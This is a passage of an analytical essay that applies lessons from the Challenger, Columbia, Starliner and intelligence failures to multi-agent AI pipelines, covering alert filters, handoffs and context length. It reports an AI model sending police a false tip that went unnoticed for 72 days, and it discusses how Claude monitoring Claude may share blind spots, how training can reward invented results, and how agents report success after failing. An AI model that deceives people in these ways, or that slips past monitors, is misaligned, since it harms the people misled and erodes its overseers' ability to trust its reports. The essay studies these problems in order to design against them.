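The political scientist Richard Betts went further in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), arguing that some intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence is usually ambiguous, so leaders can find support in it for what they already believe, and he thought leaders made the worst mistakes more often than analysts did. He also argued that every remedy has drawbacks. An agency that warns more readily will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and people who hear many false alarms stop responding. Similarly, a devil's advocate who objects to everything as part of the job becomes easy to ignore.

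In the spring of 1973, Israel prepared for an Egyptian attack that never came. Its military intelligence chiefs had thought war unlikely, and the quiet summer made their judgement look right. They still thought war unlikely in early October, just before Egypt and Syria attacked.

Other scholars have replied that particular failures could have been avoided. Ariel Levite, in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), disputed that good signals were plentiful before Pearl Harbor. He compared the attack with the Battle of Midway six months later, when codebreakers worked out where and roughly when the Japanese fleet would strike, and the American commander acted on their warning. On this view, the Americans had needed better intelligence before Pearl Harbor, not a better way of sorting what they had. In *Spying Blind* (2007), Amy Zegart blamed the failures before September 2001 on agencies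 that had not adapted after the Cold War, despite repeated official calls for reform.

Both sides can be right. Suppose an agency faces 50 threats and has a 95% chance of catching each. Any one failure is avoidable, since the agency usually catches such threats. But the chance that it catches all 50 is only about 8% (0.95⁵⁰), so at least one failure is very likely. Betts's argument is therefore a good reason to prepare for missed warnings, but a poor excuse for a specific one, such as the FBI's failure to show Moussaoui's photograph to Ressam, which had little to do with noise.

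### Why more reporting can leave people knowing less

Organizations often respond to a missed warning by requiring people to share more information. Vaughan pointed out that rules requiring this can leave people knowing less. If people had questions about only one in 100,000 of the shuttle's 60 million parts before a launch, there would be 600 questions, and an official who spent two minutes on each would need 20 hours. In practice the official reads a few and relies on someone else's opinion of the rest, even though the rules were supposed to reduce that dependence.

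Wide distribution also weakens responsibility. When 40 people receive a document, each can assume that somebody better qualified has read it, and the author can truthfully say that everybody was informed. If an organization instead reports only what has changed since the last report, dangers it has already accepted no longer appear, as had happened with O-ring erosion by January 1986.

In HiddenBench, forcing agents to disclose everything nearly eliminated their failures, but each group had only a few facts. If 50 agents in a pipeline each sent their full record to all the others, they would be closer to NASA's position.

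### What a filter can and can't do

A common answer is to filter the messages. Suppose a hospital's AI systems produce 10,000 messages a day, of which 5 are real warnings. A filter catches 90% of the real warnings and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. On an average day it produces

0.90 × 5 + 0.02 × 9,995 = 4.5 + 199.9 ≈ 204 alerts.

Only 4.5 of these alerts, or about 2%, are real. The filter is right about roughly 98% of all messages, but harmless messages outnumber real warnings so heavily that even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. For half of the alerts to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.045% of harmless messages, or one in 2,200.

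The filter is still useful, because one in 45 alerts is real, compared with one in 2,000 messages. Whether that is good enough depends on how many alerts somebody can read. Suppose a nurse can check 50 alerts a day, chosen at random.

| Filter | Alerts a day | Real warnings flagged | Real warnings the nurse reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 10% | 1,004 | 4.95 | 0.2 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 204 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
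| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.4% | 43 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The nurse reads the most warnings with the strictest filter, even though it catches the fewest, which illustrates Vaughan's paradox. With time for 204 alerts, the nurse would do better with the middle filter.

A second filter could check the alerts from the first. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about four real warnings and four false ones, after discarding another tenth of the real ones. But if the two filters' errors had a correlation of 0.39, like those of the nine AI judges, about 80 false alerts would remain and only 5% of the alerts would be real.

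### One long context or several short ones

Instead of filtering, a pipeline's designer can divide the material among several agents so that none has too much to read. But those agents must then communicate through handoffs, which lose information. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, describe this as a trade-off between two costs:

- The attention tax is the extra risk of failure at each step because one agent is carrying a long context, compared with a fresh agent that starts from a summary.
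- The handoff tax is the extra risk of failure because the fresh agent has only a summary of the earlier work, after allowing for the benefit of its shorter context.

They measure risk as −ln(1 − ε), where ε is the chance that a step fails. This is close to ε when ε is small, and it lets them add the risks of successive steps.

Suppose a task has L steps, and each adds k tokens to the context. Summaries are s tokens long, each extra token in the context adds λ to the risk of a step, and each handoff adds h. In the simplest design, a fresh agent takes over after every step. By step t, a single agent is carrying k(t − 1) − s more tokens than a fresh agent would, so its attention tax for that step is λ times that number. Adding up all the steps after the first gives

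total attention tax = (L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs).

The L − 1 handoffs cost (L − 1)h. Dividing the work is therefore better when

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

In Anchan and Sen's example, an agent checks a financial ledger. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, a summary takes 300, λ is 0.000005 and h is 0.02. The formula gives 21.5, so one agent is better for up to 21 transactions, and a chain of agents that hands off after every transaction is better from 22. On a long ledger, handing off after every four or five transactions would be better still, because it avoids most of the attention tax with far fewer handoffs.

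If length doesn't affect an agent's accuracy, λ is zero and a single agent is always at least as good as several. Earlier researchers had reached this conclusion from the data-processing inequality, which doesn't account for how well an agent uses the information it has. Under the model, a handoff should also be lengthened until the harm from the next token's demand on attention would equal the benefit of the information it preserves.

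Anchan and Sen tested the model on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with its reasoning set to low. They began with arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The share of wrong answers barely changed, from 5.5% without the text to 6% with the most text. But the instructions at the top also asked for a final line in a particular format, and the share of answers without that line rose from 0% to 25.5%. Of the 51 answers missing the line, 47 had the right number. This pattern is worrying for an agent whose instructions include a safety restriction, though Anchan and Sen didn't test restrictions.

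Ledgers were much harder because each step depended on earlier ones. The model got 2.7% of steps wrong with less than 2,000 tokens of context and 71% wrong with more than 36,000. Anchan and Sen then compared a single agent with a chain in which a new agent took over after every five transactions.

| Transactions in the ledger | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, chain of agents |
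|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The model had predicted, from measurements of single agents and individual handoffs, that the chain would win at all three lengths. It also predicted, to within 9 percentage points, how often a ledger would have every step right, apart from percentage fees, and every note would carry the balance forward unchanged. But the model put the crossover at 10 transactions, and the shortest ledger had 20, so nobody has tested whether one agent does better on short ledgers. Anchan and Sen's estimate of the handoff tax was too imprecise to rule out zero, and they chose their method of analysis after the runs were complete.

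The ledger also made handoffs unusually easy. A later transaction could refer to an open payment or to one of the last twelve transactions, and each agent had instructions to put exactly those in its note. In Liu's small worlds, where nobody knew in advance which observations would matter, repeated summarizing did far more damage.

Stronger models probably lose less accuracy as their contexts grow, which would favour a single agent for longer tasks, but they can still gain from a good division of labour. Anchan and Sen discuss a benchmark by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which models track several investors' transactions through long tables of prices. When an expert split the work by investor, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5, while the older GPT-4o's rose only from 22.1 to 22.6. Automated splits added at most 6.6 points, so the quality of the split mattered more than the number of agents.

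### How many findings reach the top

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) is less favourable to dividing work. It defines yield as the number of findings that survive to the agent that writes the final answer. Suppose an agent that receives b findings keeps each with probability Cb^(−δ), where C is the chance of keeping a finding that arrives alone and δ measures how quickly that chance falls as more findings arrive. One agent with N findings then keeps CN^(1−δ) of them on average.

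Now put the agents in k tiers, with each agent receiving N^(1/k) findings. A finding has to survive k summaries, so its chance is Cᵏ × N^(−δ), and the yield is

Y = CᵏN^(1−δ).

The crowding term is the same for any number of tiers. Smaller contexts reduce the loss at each summary, but the extra summaries exactly cancel that gain. Each extra summary also introduces another factor of C.

He estimated C at 0.57 and δ at 0.34 from records of AI research agents in production use. A separate set of multi-agent records suggested that about one in sixteen sets of instructions sends an agent off target. Together, these estimates imply that each added tier loses about 46% of the findings. Given 100 findings, one agent would include about 12 in its answer, and two tiers would include about 6.

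Extra tiers do protect the top agent from errors. Its context lasts for the whole task, so a mistake there can affect everything afterwards, whereas a mistake in a temporary agent's context may disappear with that agent. In the two-tier system, the top agent receives 10 findings instead of 100, so it has fewer chances to take in a bad one. Weighing this benefit against the loss of findings, He recommends two or three tiers at the values measured.

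One analysis provides fairly direct evidence on crowding. It tracked 98,768 web addresses that appeared in AI agents' search results and recorded whether the agents ever used them. Among addresses that appeared when an agent had 6 to 12 chances left to open a page, agents used 11.5% when only 5 to 15 addresses had appeared so far, but 3.0% when more than 250 had. Some of this decline could be good judgement, because an agent that already has many sources may need fewer new ones.

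The same doubt applies more strongly to the loss at each tier. He estimated C by checking whether an agent mentioned a lone search result in its next message. Agents didn't mention 43% of such results, but some of those were presumably useless and rightly left out. Yield counts every finding equally, while Wohlstetter's problem was that most of them should have been ignored. A perfect summarizer of the 10,000 hospital messages would pass on only 5, so its yield would be very low.

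This helps reconcile the two studies. The ledger notes listed the few facts a successor needed, and a handoff reduced its chance of success by only about 3.5%. The other study measured agents choosing among sources of unknown value without being told which ones mattered. Dividing work is safest when the designer can specify what a handoff must contain, because otherwise each tier adds another chance to mistake important information for noise.

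Agents in production don't seem to weigh these costs as they work. In 743,819 tool calls, He found that agents were no more likely to delegate as their contexts filled up. They mostly delegated at the start of a session, before they could know how much they would have to read.

### How long a record can go unread

Software can keep a complete record of what an agent did, but someone still has to read it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case with unusually clear dates, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website.

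| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | The website records the tip |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it |
| 7 or 8 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) attributes the date of discovery to the police. The police also say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Discovery took 72 days, and telling the police took another nine or ten.

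Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police also had a record of the tip. After Anthropic contacted them, they found it in the website's files, marked as spam. For the murder investigation, the filter had handled the tip correctly. But because it was marked as spam, nobody at the police department had a reason to ask where it came from.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier incident, from January 2026, that took longer to find. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but did not include the relevant ones, so a better filter would not have helped. Anthropic identified the relevant transcripts only in August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and published the finding on 9 September.

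Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A person reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to finish. An automatic first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, close to the rate in the hospital example. Reading those would still take one person 77 years, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

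Finding all four again is a useful but weak check on the search, because a search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. The reviewer was also Claude, which may overlook the same things as the Claude models whose transcripts it read.

Two cases are too few to show how long such delays usually last, and the delay can't be known for actions that nobody has discovered yet. A pipeline's owner could measure the delay by planting harmless test events in the logs and timing how long people take to report them.

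## Rival explanations, and how AI components differ from people

Much of the comparison so far relies on Vaughan's account of NASA. If she was wrong about why NASA launched Challenger, designers who apply her lessons to pipelines could fix the wrong problem. Others who investigated the launch, or took part in it, explain it differently.

### Whether anybody knew that the joint was dangerous

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, blamed people who had the relevant facts and didn't pass them on to their superiors. It found that managers at NASA's Marshall center tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. It also found that Thiokol's management reversed its advice, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer".

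The engineers' early warnings support this account. In January 1978 Marshall's own engineers wrote in a memo that proper sealing of the joint was "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". A year later, in a second memo, they called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to either memo. In 1980 NASA approved a document that classified the joint as having a backup seal, but also stated that nobody could verify the backup once the motor reached about 40% of its maximum pressure.

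*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of the Marshall history *Power to Explore*, argues that the managers nevertheless believed the joints were safe. By 1980, seven test firings of the whole motor had succeeded, and managers gave these more weight than the leaks in separate pressure tests. Leon Ray, the main author of the memos, told investigators that he could pick up the phone and talk to anybody, and often had. On this view, his warnings reached his superiors, who disagreed with them. The chapter says the investigators "tended to read history backwards", but it relies partly on what the managers said after the accident, when they had an obvious reason to remember being confident.

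Vaughan found that managers followed NASA's rules, which counters the charge that they must have known of the danger because they broke rules to hide it. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her work by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, gives the example of waivers. A waiver was a formal NASA procedure, but some commissioners took it to mean that managers had recklessly disregarded a requirement.

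But following the rules doesn't show what the managers believed. A manager who privately feared the joint could have filled in every form correctly. The Commission itself provided better evidence when it found that Marshall's project managers thought they had "ample margin" to fly with eroded O-rings, provided each joint passed a leak check.

Roger Boisjoly's testimony makes it harder to call the launch an honest mistake. He said that no engineer in the Utah room spoke in favour of launching, and that he felt management was under great pressure. In a first-person account of the Utah meeting, published by the Online Ethics Center, Jerry Mason says softly, as soon as the line is muted, that they have to make a management decision. The writer was furious because he expected the managers to reverse the engineers' recommendation.

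But Boisjoly also testified that he had been comfortable flying in normal conditions. For roughly the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, the second O-ring could take over if the first failed to seal, but after that it was much less likely to. That night he feared the cold might delay the first seal into that later period, though he couldn't say by how much. Thiokol's managers used the same backup in their case for launching, arguing that the first O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far and that the second was in position if the first didn't seal.

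Whether "they knew" therefore depends on what they are supposed to have known.

| Claim | Who knew or believed it before the launch |
|---|---|
| Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights | The booster engineers and managers |
| Cold could delay the seal | Thiokol's engineers believed it, and NASA's booster managers had heard their argument |
| The joint would fail the next morning | Nobody could show it, though one engineer feared a catastrophe |
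| Thiokol had first advised against launching | People on the call and Marshall's director, but not the officials who approved the launch |

The Commission's case is strongest on the advice that never reached NASA's top officials. After the call, Allan McDonald told NASA's managers in Florida that he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. He gave three reasons for delay: the O-rings, ice on the launch pad and rough seas for the booster recovery ships. The managers said they would pass on his concerns. When they phoned Arnold Aldrich around midnight, they discussed the ships and the ice but apparently not the O-rings. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard the next morning that some people at Thiokol had opposed the launch. He didn't tell his superiors, because he had seen Thiokol's signed recommendation to launch.

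Aldrich described other gaps that fit Vaughan's account better, because they could keep him uninformed without anyone hiding anything. When he searched the records after the accident, he found that the booster project hadn't classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the system for tracking anomalies from flight to flight didn't include it. The budget for testing new joint designs went directly between Marshall and headquarters. If it had come through his office, he said, he would have realized something was going on.

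Both accounts can be partly right. Structural secrecy is a good explanation of why people like Aldrich didn't see the long history of damage, but a weaker one of why managers who had just heard a direct warning didn't mention it in a phone call. Vaughan accepts that production pressure played a critical part, but she thinks it worked by shaping what seemed reasonable to both managers and engineers before they weighed any costs and benefits.

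### Complexity and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow traces some disasters to the technology itself. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into an accident. He called such accidents normal because they result from the design, not because they are common.

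Challenger is an awkward example because engineers had worried for years about the part that failed. Pipelines may fit the theory better. Suppose the hospital's retriever runs slowly one morning, and Agent B stops waiting and returns an empty list. The orchestrator receives no safety notices, so it skips comparing them with the maintenance records, and the summarizer writes that there is nothing of concern. The final page is wrong even though each component followed its instructions.

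Software also runs so often that rare combinations of faults become routine. A pipeline with 20 components has 190 pairs of components (20 × 19 / 2). If each component has a minor fault in one run in 1,000, independently of the others, a given pair will be faulty together in one run in a million. At 10,000 runs a day, some pair will be faulty together about twice a day. Most of these coincidences will be harmless, but designers can't test all of them in advance.

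Vaughan's theory and Perrow's suggest different repairs. If the problem is structural secrecy, as in Vaughan's theory, components need more access to one another's records. If the problem is complexity and tight coupling, as in Perrow's, every new reviewer or channel adds interactions that could go wrong, and a better repair would be to remove components or make the pipeline pause before acting. In the hospital example, either repair might work. Agent B's full record would show that the search had timed out, and a pause would give the retriever time to finish.

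### Reports that benefit the person who sends them

People may also distort reports because it is in their interest. In *Dysmemic Pressure*, McEntire (2024) describes organizations as environments in which ideas and reports compete to survive. He uses the term "dysmemic pressure" for a force that favours messages that help the people who pass them on but make the organization less able to adapt.

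The argument starts from a 1982 model by the economists Crawford and Sobel. Suppose a shuttle's readiness is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An engineer knows t and reports to a manager, who wants to act on the true value. The engineer wants the manager to act as if readiness were t + b, where b is the engineer's bias. The manager knows about the bias, so exact numbers aren't believable. If there are only two messages, "not ready" and "ready", with the boundary between them at a, the manager will treat them as meaning a/2 and (1 + a)/2, the midpoints of the two ranges. When readiness is exactly a, the engineer must have no reason to prefer either message, so both must be equally far from a + b:

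(a + b) − a/2 = (1 + a)/2 − (a + b), which gives a = 1/2 − 2b.

If b is 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, so the manager hears "ready" whenever the shuttle is between 30% and 100% ready. If b is 0.25 or more, the messages convey nothing and the manager rationally ignores them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium.

McEntire adds that simple and reassuring messages spread easily, and that people copy the beliefs of those with high status. When most reports are favourable, an unfavourable one makes its author look like the problem. His explanation works well for the bank Wells Fargo, where employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened about 3.5 million accounts that customers hadn't authorized.

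This explanation fits Challenger less well, because Thiokol's first recommendation was clear and unwelcome, the opposite of babbling. McEntire also writes at one point that the engineers signed off on the launch, but their managers did so over their objections. Incentives still mattered, since Thiokol depended on NASA's business. Motherboard's *how mistakes were made* reports that after Boisjoly testified, colleagues shunned him and his employer took him off space work. This came too late to explain anybody's silence before the launch, but it may have discouraged others from speaking up later.

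Evidence of people's private beliefs could, in principle, distinguish this explanation from Vaughan's. People who are protecting their careers should privately be more worried than their reports suggest, while members of a group that has normalized the damage should believe their own reports. But organizations seldom record private beliefs, and McEntire proposes tests of his theory without carrying them out.

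### Hindsight, and the study of disasters

Everyone who has explained the Challenger disaster already knew the outcome. An investigator who starts from the failed seal will find memos about that seal. A warning of catastrophic failure then looks decisive if nobody compares it with warnings about parts that never failed.

This objection applies to Vaughan as well as to the Commission. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, acknowledges that people typically define failures in retrospect. Her defence is that she tried to reconstruct how things looked at the time. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that she relied first on documents from before the accident because she expected hindsight to distort what people said. She also learned about the technology from Boisjoly and Ray, two engineers with little reason to excuse the managers. But engineers had written many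 of the pre-accident documents for their superiors, so these may reflect the incentives McEntire describes.

A successful prediction would be a stronger defence. In the last paragraph of her 1996 book, Vaughan predicted another accident because the causes of the first were still present, and Columbia broke up seven years later. That proves little by itself, because at Feynman's estimate of 1% per flight, 50 more flights would include a disaster about 39% of the time, whatever the cause. The resemblance between the two accidents is better evidence. The day after Columbia was lost, the shuttle programme's manager said of the repeated foam strikes, "We were comfortable with it." The Columbia investigators reached similar conclusions, but these are less independent evidence because Vaughan joined their staff and wrote a chapter of their report.

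Another objection is that researchers who study only disasters can't tell what causes them. Suppose 100 agencies do dangerous work, and 90 of them have a structure that hides information. Nine of those 90 have disasters, and so does one of the other ten. A researcher who looks only at the ten disasters will find structural secrecy in nine of them, yet the disaster rate is 10% with or without it. Thiokol's engineers made a similar mistake when they compared only the flights with damaged O-rings.

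Vaughan responded by studying a system that mostly works, American air traffic control. Like NASA, it is short of money, works to a schedule and depends on people in different places. Controllers routinely hand aircraft over to colleagues in other buildings. She observed and interviewed controllers at four facilities in the Boston area over several periods between 2000 and 2017 to learn how the system had remained safe under these pressures.

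Her comparison shows that distance, divided work and handoffs don't inevitably lead to disaster, but it doesn't show which differences between air traffic control and the shuttle program matter most. Handoffs between controllers may work because strict rules govern how an aircraft crosses from one controller's airspace to another's. Or they may work because aircraft are standardized and therefore better understood than the experimental shuttle was. If standardization is the reason, short handoffs could be enough in a pipeline that processes routine invoices but dangerous in one that investigates a new kind of pump failure.

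Experiments on AI systems largely avoid this problem, because researchers can count successes as well as failures. But their choice of tasks can reintroduce selection bias. HiddenBench includes only tasks that agents usually failed when given partial information, so its failure rates don't estimate how often agents fail at ordinary work.

### Training in place of a career

An AI component has no salary or promotion to lose, so anonymous hotlines and protection from dismissal are irrelevant to it. These measures can still help the people who build the pipeline.

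Incentives still matter, because developers train models by rewarding some outputs over others. McEntire predicts that reports get worse when the person who receives them also evaluates their author. Training often works this way, since the rater who reads an answer also scores it. A rater who prefers agreement or results that look finished can teach the model to produce them, even when the truth is less satisfying.

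Suppose raters give 1 point for a report that looks complete, 0.3 for an honest admission of failure and −1 when they catch an invented result. If they catch a fraction d of inventions, the average score for inventing a result is

(1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d.

If raters give honest admissions 0.3 points, training rewards invention unless they catch more than 35% of it. Raising the score for honest admissions to 0.8 would lower that threshold to 10%.

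The lesson is stronger for AI in one respect, because a model can carry a habit from training into every pipeline that uses it, while an employee may become more candid in a new job with a better manager. The hospital can't change the rewards used in training unless it trains the model itself.

### What copies, reruns and logs change

Disputes about causes are easier to settle in an AI pipeline than at NASA because the pipeline can be rerun. For example, researchers can give two copies of an agent the same evidence, include the orchestrator's objections for only one of them, and repeat the test many times to measure how often the objections change the answer.

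The lesson about normalization also applies less strongly to agents that can be copied. Vaughan recommended frequent visits by outside regulators, partly because outsiders can see what insiders take for granted. A fresh copy of an agent is easy to create and can act as an outsider because it has no memory of the faults that earlier copies accepted. The copy loses some of this advantage if it reads notes from those earlier runs, and it still has whatever habits the model learned in training.

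Organizations also worry about losing experienced staff, whose successors may need years to learn what they knew. This matters less for AI agents, since Liu found no detectable loss from replacing an agent when the new one received the complete record. But someone still has to keep that record, and a long one takes up much of the agent's context.

Designers can log every message in a pipeline, so a warning is less likely to disappear without a trace. NASA kept records too, and Vaughan had more than 122,000 pages of them. But the half-hour discussion in Utah that decided the launch took place with the line muted, so investigators had to rely heavily on people's memories. A pipeline's log could include the equivalent discussion.

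However, a log of messages may not contain the reasoning behind them, because models can solve some hard problems without writing out their reasoning. An investigator may see that the reviewer received the pump's software version and approved the pump anyway, but not why. The lesson from NASA, that people can have a fact without understanding it, is therefore just as important in pipelines. Asking the reviewer afterwards may not help, because it can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision. A more reliable check is to rerun the reviewer without the software version and see whether its decision changes.

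### Fewer disagreements and no informal contact

In a 1977 test, engineers filled a booster case with fluid at 50% above launch pressure. The case went through 20 pressure cycles, and the O-rings leaked only in the last ones. *The Challenger Accident* reports that Thiokol called the test a complete success. Some of Marshall's engineers concluded from the same result that the design was flawed. Their disagreement left a written record of the danger, but it didn't get the joint fixed.

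Vaughan notes that NASA formed its work groups from people with different specialties to bring out contradictory views. Copies of one model would have been less likely to disagree than these specialists. Giving five copies different job titles is probably a poor substitute for real differences in expertise, because even different models make many of the same mistakes. Having reviewers with different backgrounds therefore matters even more for AI than for people.

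People also get around faulty channels by talking to one another. Ray could phone anyone at Marshall, and NASA's engineers could talk daily with their counterparts at Thiokol. During Columbia's flight, Wayne Hale phoned the military about pictures without waiting for a formal request. These contacts didn't prevent the Challenger or Columbia accidents, but in many organizations they presumably catch smaller problems.

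AI components usually have only the channels their designers gave them. Well-designed formal channels therefore matter even more in pipelines than in human organizations, because nothing else will make up for a missing one. Advice to put departments in the same building or encourage colleagues to have lunch together doesn't apply. Pipelines do have the advantage that components can confer off the record only if someone gives them a channel without a log, whereas Thiokol's managers could mute the line and confer in private.

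### The same failure for different reasons

Students and AI agents both fail hidden-profile tasks, but possibly for different reasons. A student may forget a fact or keep quiet to avoid looking foolish, while an agent may have been told to be brief or have learned in training to agree. Researchers can look for the cause by changing one condition at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
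|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Let members keep their written facts during the discussion | People improve, while agents that already had the facts in context don't |
| Fear of looking foolish | Collect facts anonymously | People share more |
| Instructions to be brief | Remove the limit on message length | Agents share more |
| A tendency to agree | Have members record an answer before they see anyone else's | The recorded answers are better than the final ones |

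The forced-disclosure test in HiddenBench showed that agents could use the facts, but not why they had held them back.

Comparing agents that report success after failing a task with employees who hide bad news gives designers a reason to check what agents leave out of their reports, but it is less useful for choosing a remedy. A manager who promises not to punish bad news may remove an employee's reason for hiding it. The same promise in an agent's instructions might also help, but if training rewarded the agent for answers that looked finished, the promise would not undo that training.

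## Remedies that organizations tried, and a pipeline designed with them

After the Challenger and Columbia disasters and the September 11 attacks, NASA and the American intelligence agencies changed how they were organized. Later events showed how well some of these changes worked, so pipeline designers can learn from the remedies as well as the failures.

### Independent safety staff at NASA

The commission that investigated the Challenger accident recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office in 1986, but in 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the office's head had never had that authority. Safety staff still got their funding from the centres and programmes whose work they checked.

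The Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, and be the only body that could grant waivers. Its power over anomalies could have mattered in October 2002, when shuttle managers classified the loss of foam from the bipod ramp in a way that didn't require them to delay the next launch.

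NASA set up a technical authority in 2005 and soon reorganized it. Specialists in engineering, safety and health now each have a reporting line to headquarters that bypasses programme managers. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, founded in 2003, runs its own tests and analyses. Any employee can ask it to look at a problem, an option Rodney Rocha didn't have when he requested pictures of Columbia's wing.

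NASA also wrote a procedure for formal dissent. Employees who disagree with a decision can support it anyway or take the disagreement to the next level of management. Both sides write down the facts and their positions and present them together, and the decision-maker must answer in writing. The dissenter can appeal as far as the administrator.

An early test came in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and overruled them. They didn't appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Unlike before Challenger, the warning and the reasons for it had reached the head of the agency. Discovery landed safely, but that doesn't show that Griffin was right, just as 24 successful flights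 didn't show that the O-rings were safe.

### The Starliner flight of 2024

NASA's channels faced a harder test in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts for the first time. Five thrusters failed as it approached the space station, and for a while it couldn't move forward. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. Engineers and managers then spent the summer arguing about whether Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams could safely return in it. NASA brought Starliner back empty in September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

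The decision turned out to be right. Another thruster failed during the descent, and The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes investigators who wrote that losing the one remaining backup would have killed a crew.

People who examined the decision disagree about how well the channels had worked. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts who advise NASA and Congress, wrote in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that the technical authorities "had an appropriate voice" and that NASA had demanded proof that the return was safe instead of making dissenters prove that it wasn't. An independent team later interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, and some of them had felt that dissenters did have to prove the return was unsafe. The team reported that the technical authorities felt undervalued or ignored, and that it took "governance intervention" to get more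 data analysed before the final decision (quoted in Roberto, 2026, *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*).

Both accounts may be accurate. The panel had watched formal meetings, where specialists got to speak, while the investigators asked people what speaking up had been like. One interviewee compared it to "pushing a rock uphill". Another recalled colleagues asking why they should bother, since a manager had already chosen a direction. The warning got through, but with more effort than a well-designed channel should require. The astronauts could also wait on the station for another spacecraft, which helped. Linda Ham had believed nothing could be done for Columbia's crew, but Starliner's managers had no such reason to disregard bad news.

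The reforms did worse before the launch. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first one had shown that they might get hotter than they were qualified for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without settling that question. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman wrote in a letter published by NASASpaceflight (2026) that the earlier investigations had often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted an "unexplained anomaly". NASA had treated foam in a similar way. The advisory panel couldn't work out how anyone had come to waive the rule on how many thruster failures the crew module must survive, apparently without data to justify it. The Columbia board had wanted an independent authority to control this kind of waiver.

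Information dependency had also returned. NASA had bought flights from Boeing with a "hands-off approach", which the investigators named as a root cause because it left the agency knowing too little about the spacecraft. The programme was also under schedule pressure for years. The Space Review reports that for 41 months of the five years before the flight, a launch was planned within the next six months.

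NASA didn't declare a mishap at the time, although the cost was about 100 times the threshold for its most serious category, and the programme at first investigated itself. The label again determined what had to happen next, and Charlie Precourt, a member of the advisory panel, told Ars Technica that without a declaration it was unclear who owned the risk and who could make decisions, Gizmodo reports. NASA declared the mishap in February 2026, and the panel now recommends declaring mishaps promptly. Astronauts won't fly on Starliner again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

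### Shared intelligence that nobody combined

Congress responded to the failures of 2001 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act created a director of national intelligence to lead the separate agencies, gave a National Counterterrorism Center the job of combining what those agencies knew about terrorism, and required wider sharing of information.

The director's office then set rules for how analysts write, in two directives first issued in 2007. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. Its current version also assigns fixed ranges to probability words, so that "likely" means 55% to 80%. Directive 206 covers provenance, the record of where a claim came from and how well it was supported. Analysts must cite their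 sources and describe anything that affects how much a reader should trust them. The 2002 estimate on Iraq called Curveball "credible" and cited "multiple sensitive sources", and neither phrase would satisfy these rules.

It's harder to show that the directives improved anyone's judgement. Marcoci and colleagues, in *Better Together* (2019), had 15 people use the standards of Directive 203 to grade 64 reports on invented problems. Individual graders were unreliable, but averages over several graders were much more reliable, and the researchers advise using at least three. They tested whether people can tell when a report meets the standards, not whether such reports are more often right.

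On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian trained by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear. The device caught fire but didn't explode. In November, his father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria that his son had fallen in with extremists in Yemen. American intelligence agencies also had part of a name and reports that the group in Yemen was preparing an attack and working with a Nigerian. Abdulmutallab was in the counterterrorism center's database, but nobody had put him on the no-fly list. He had an American visa, which a first search missed because somebody had misspelled his name.

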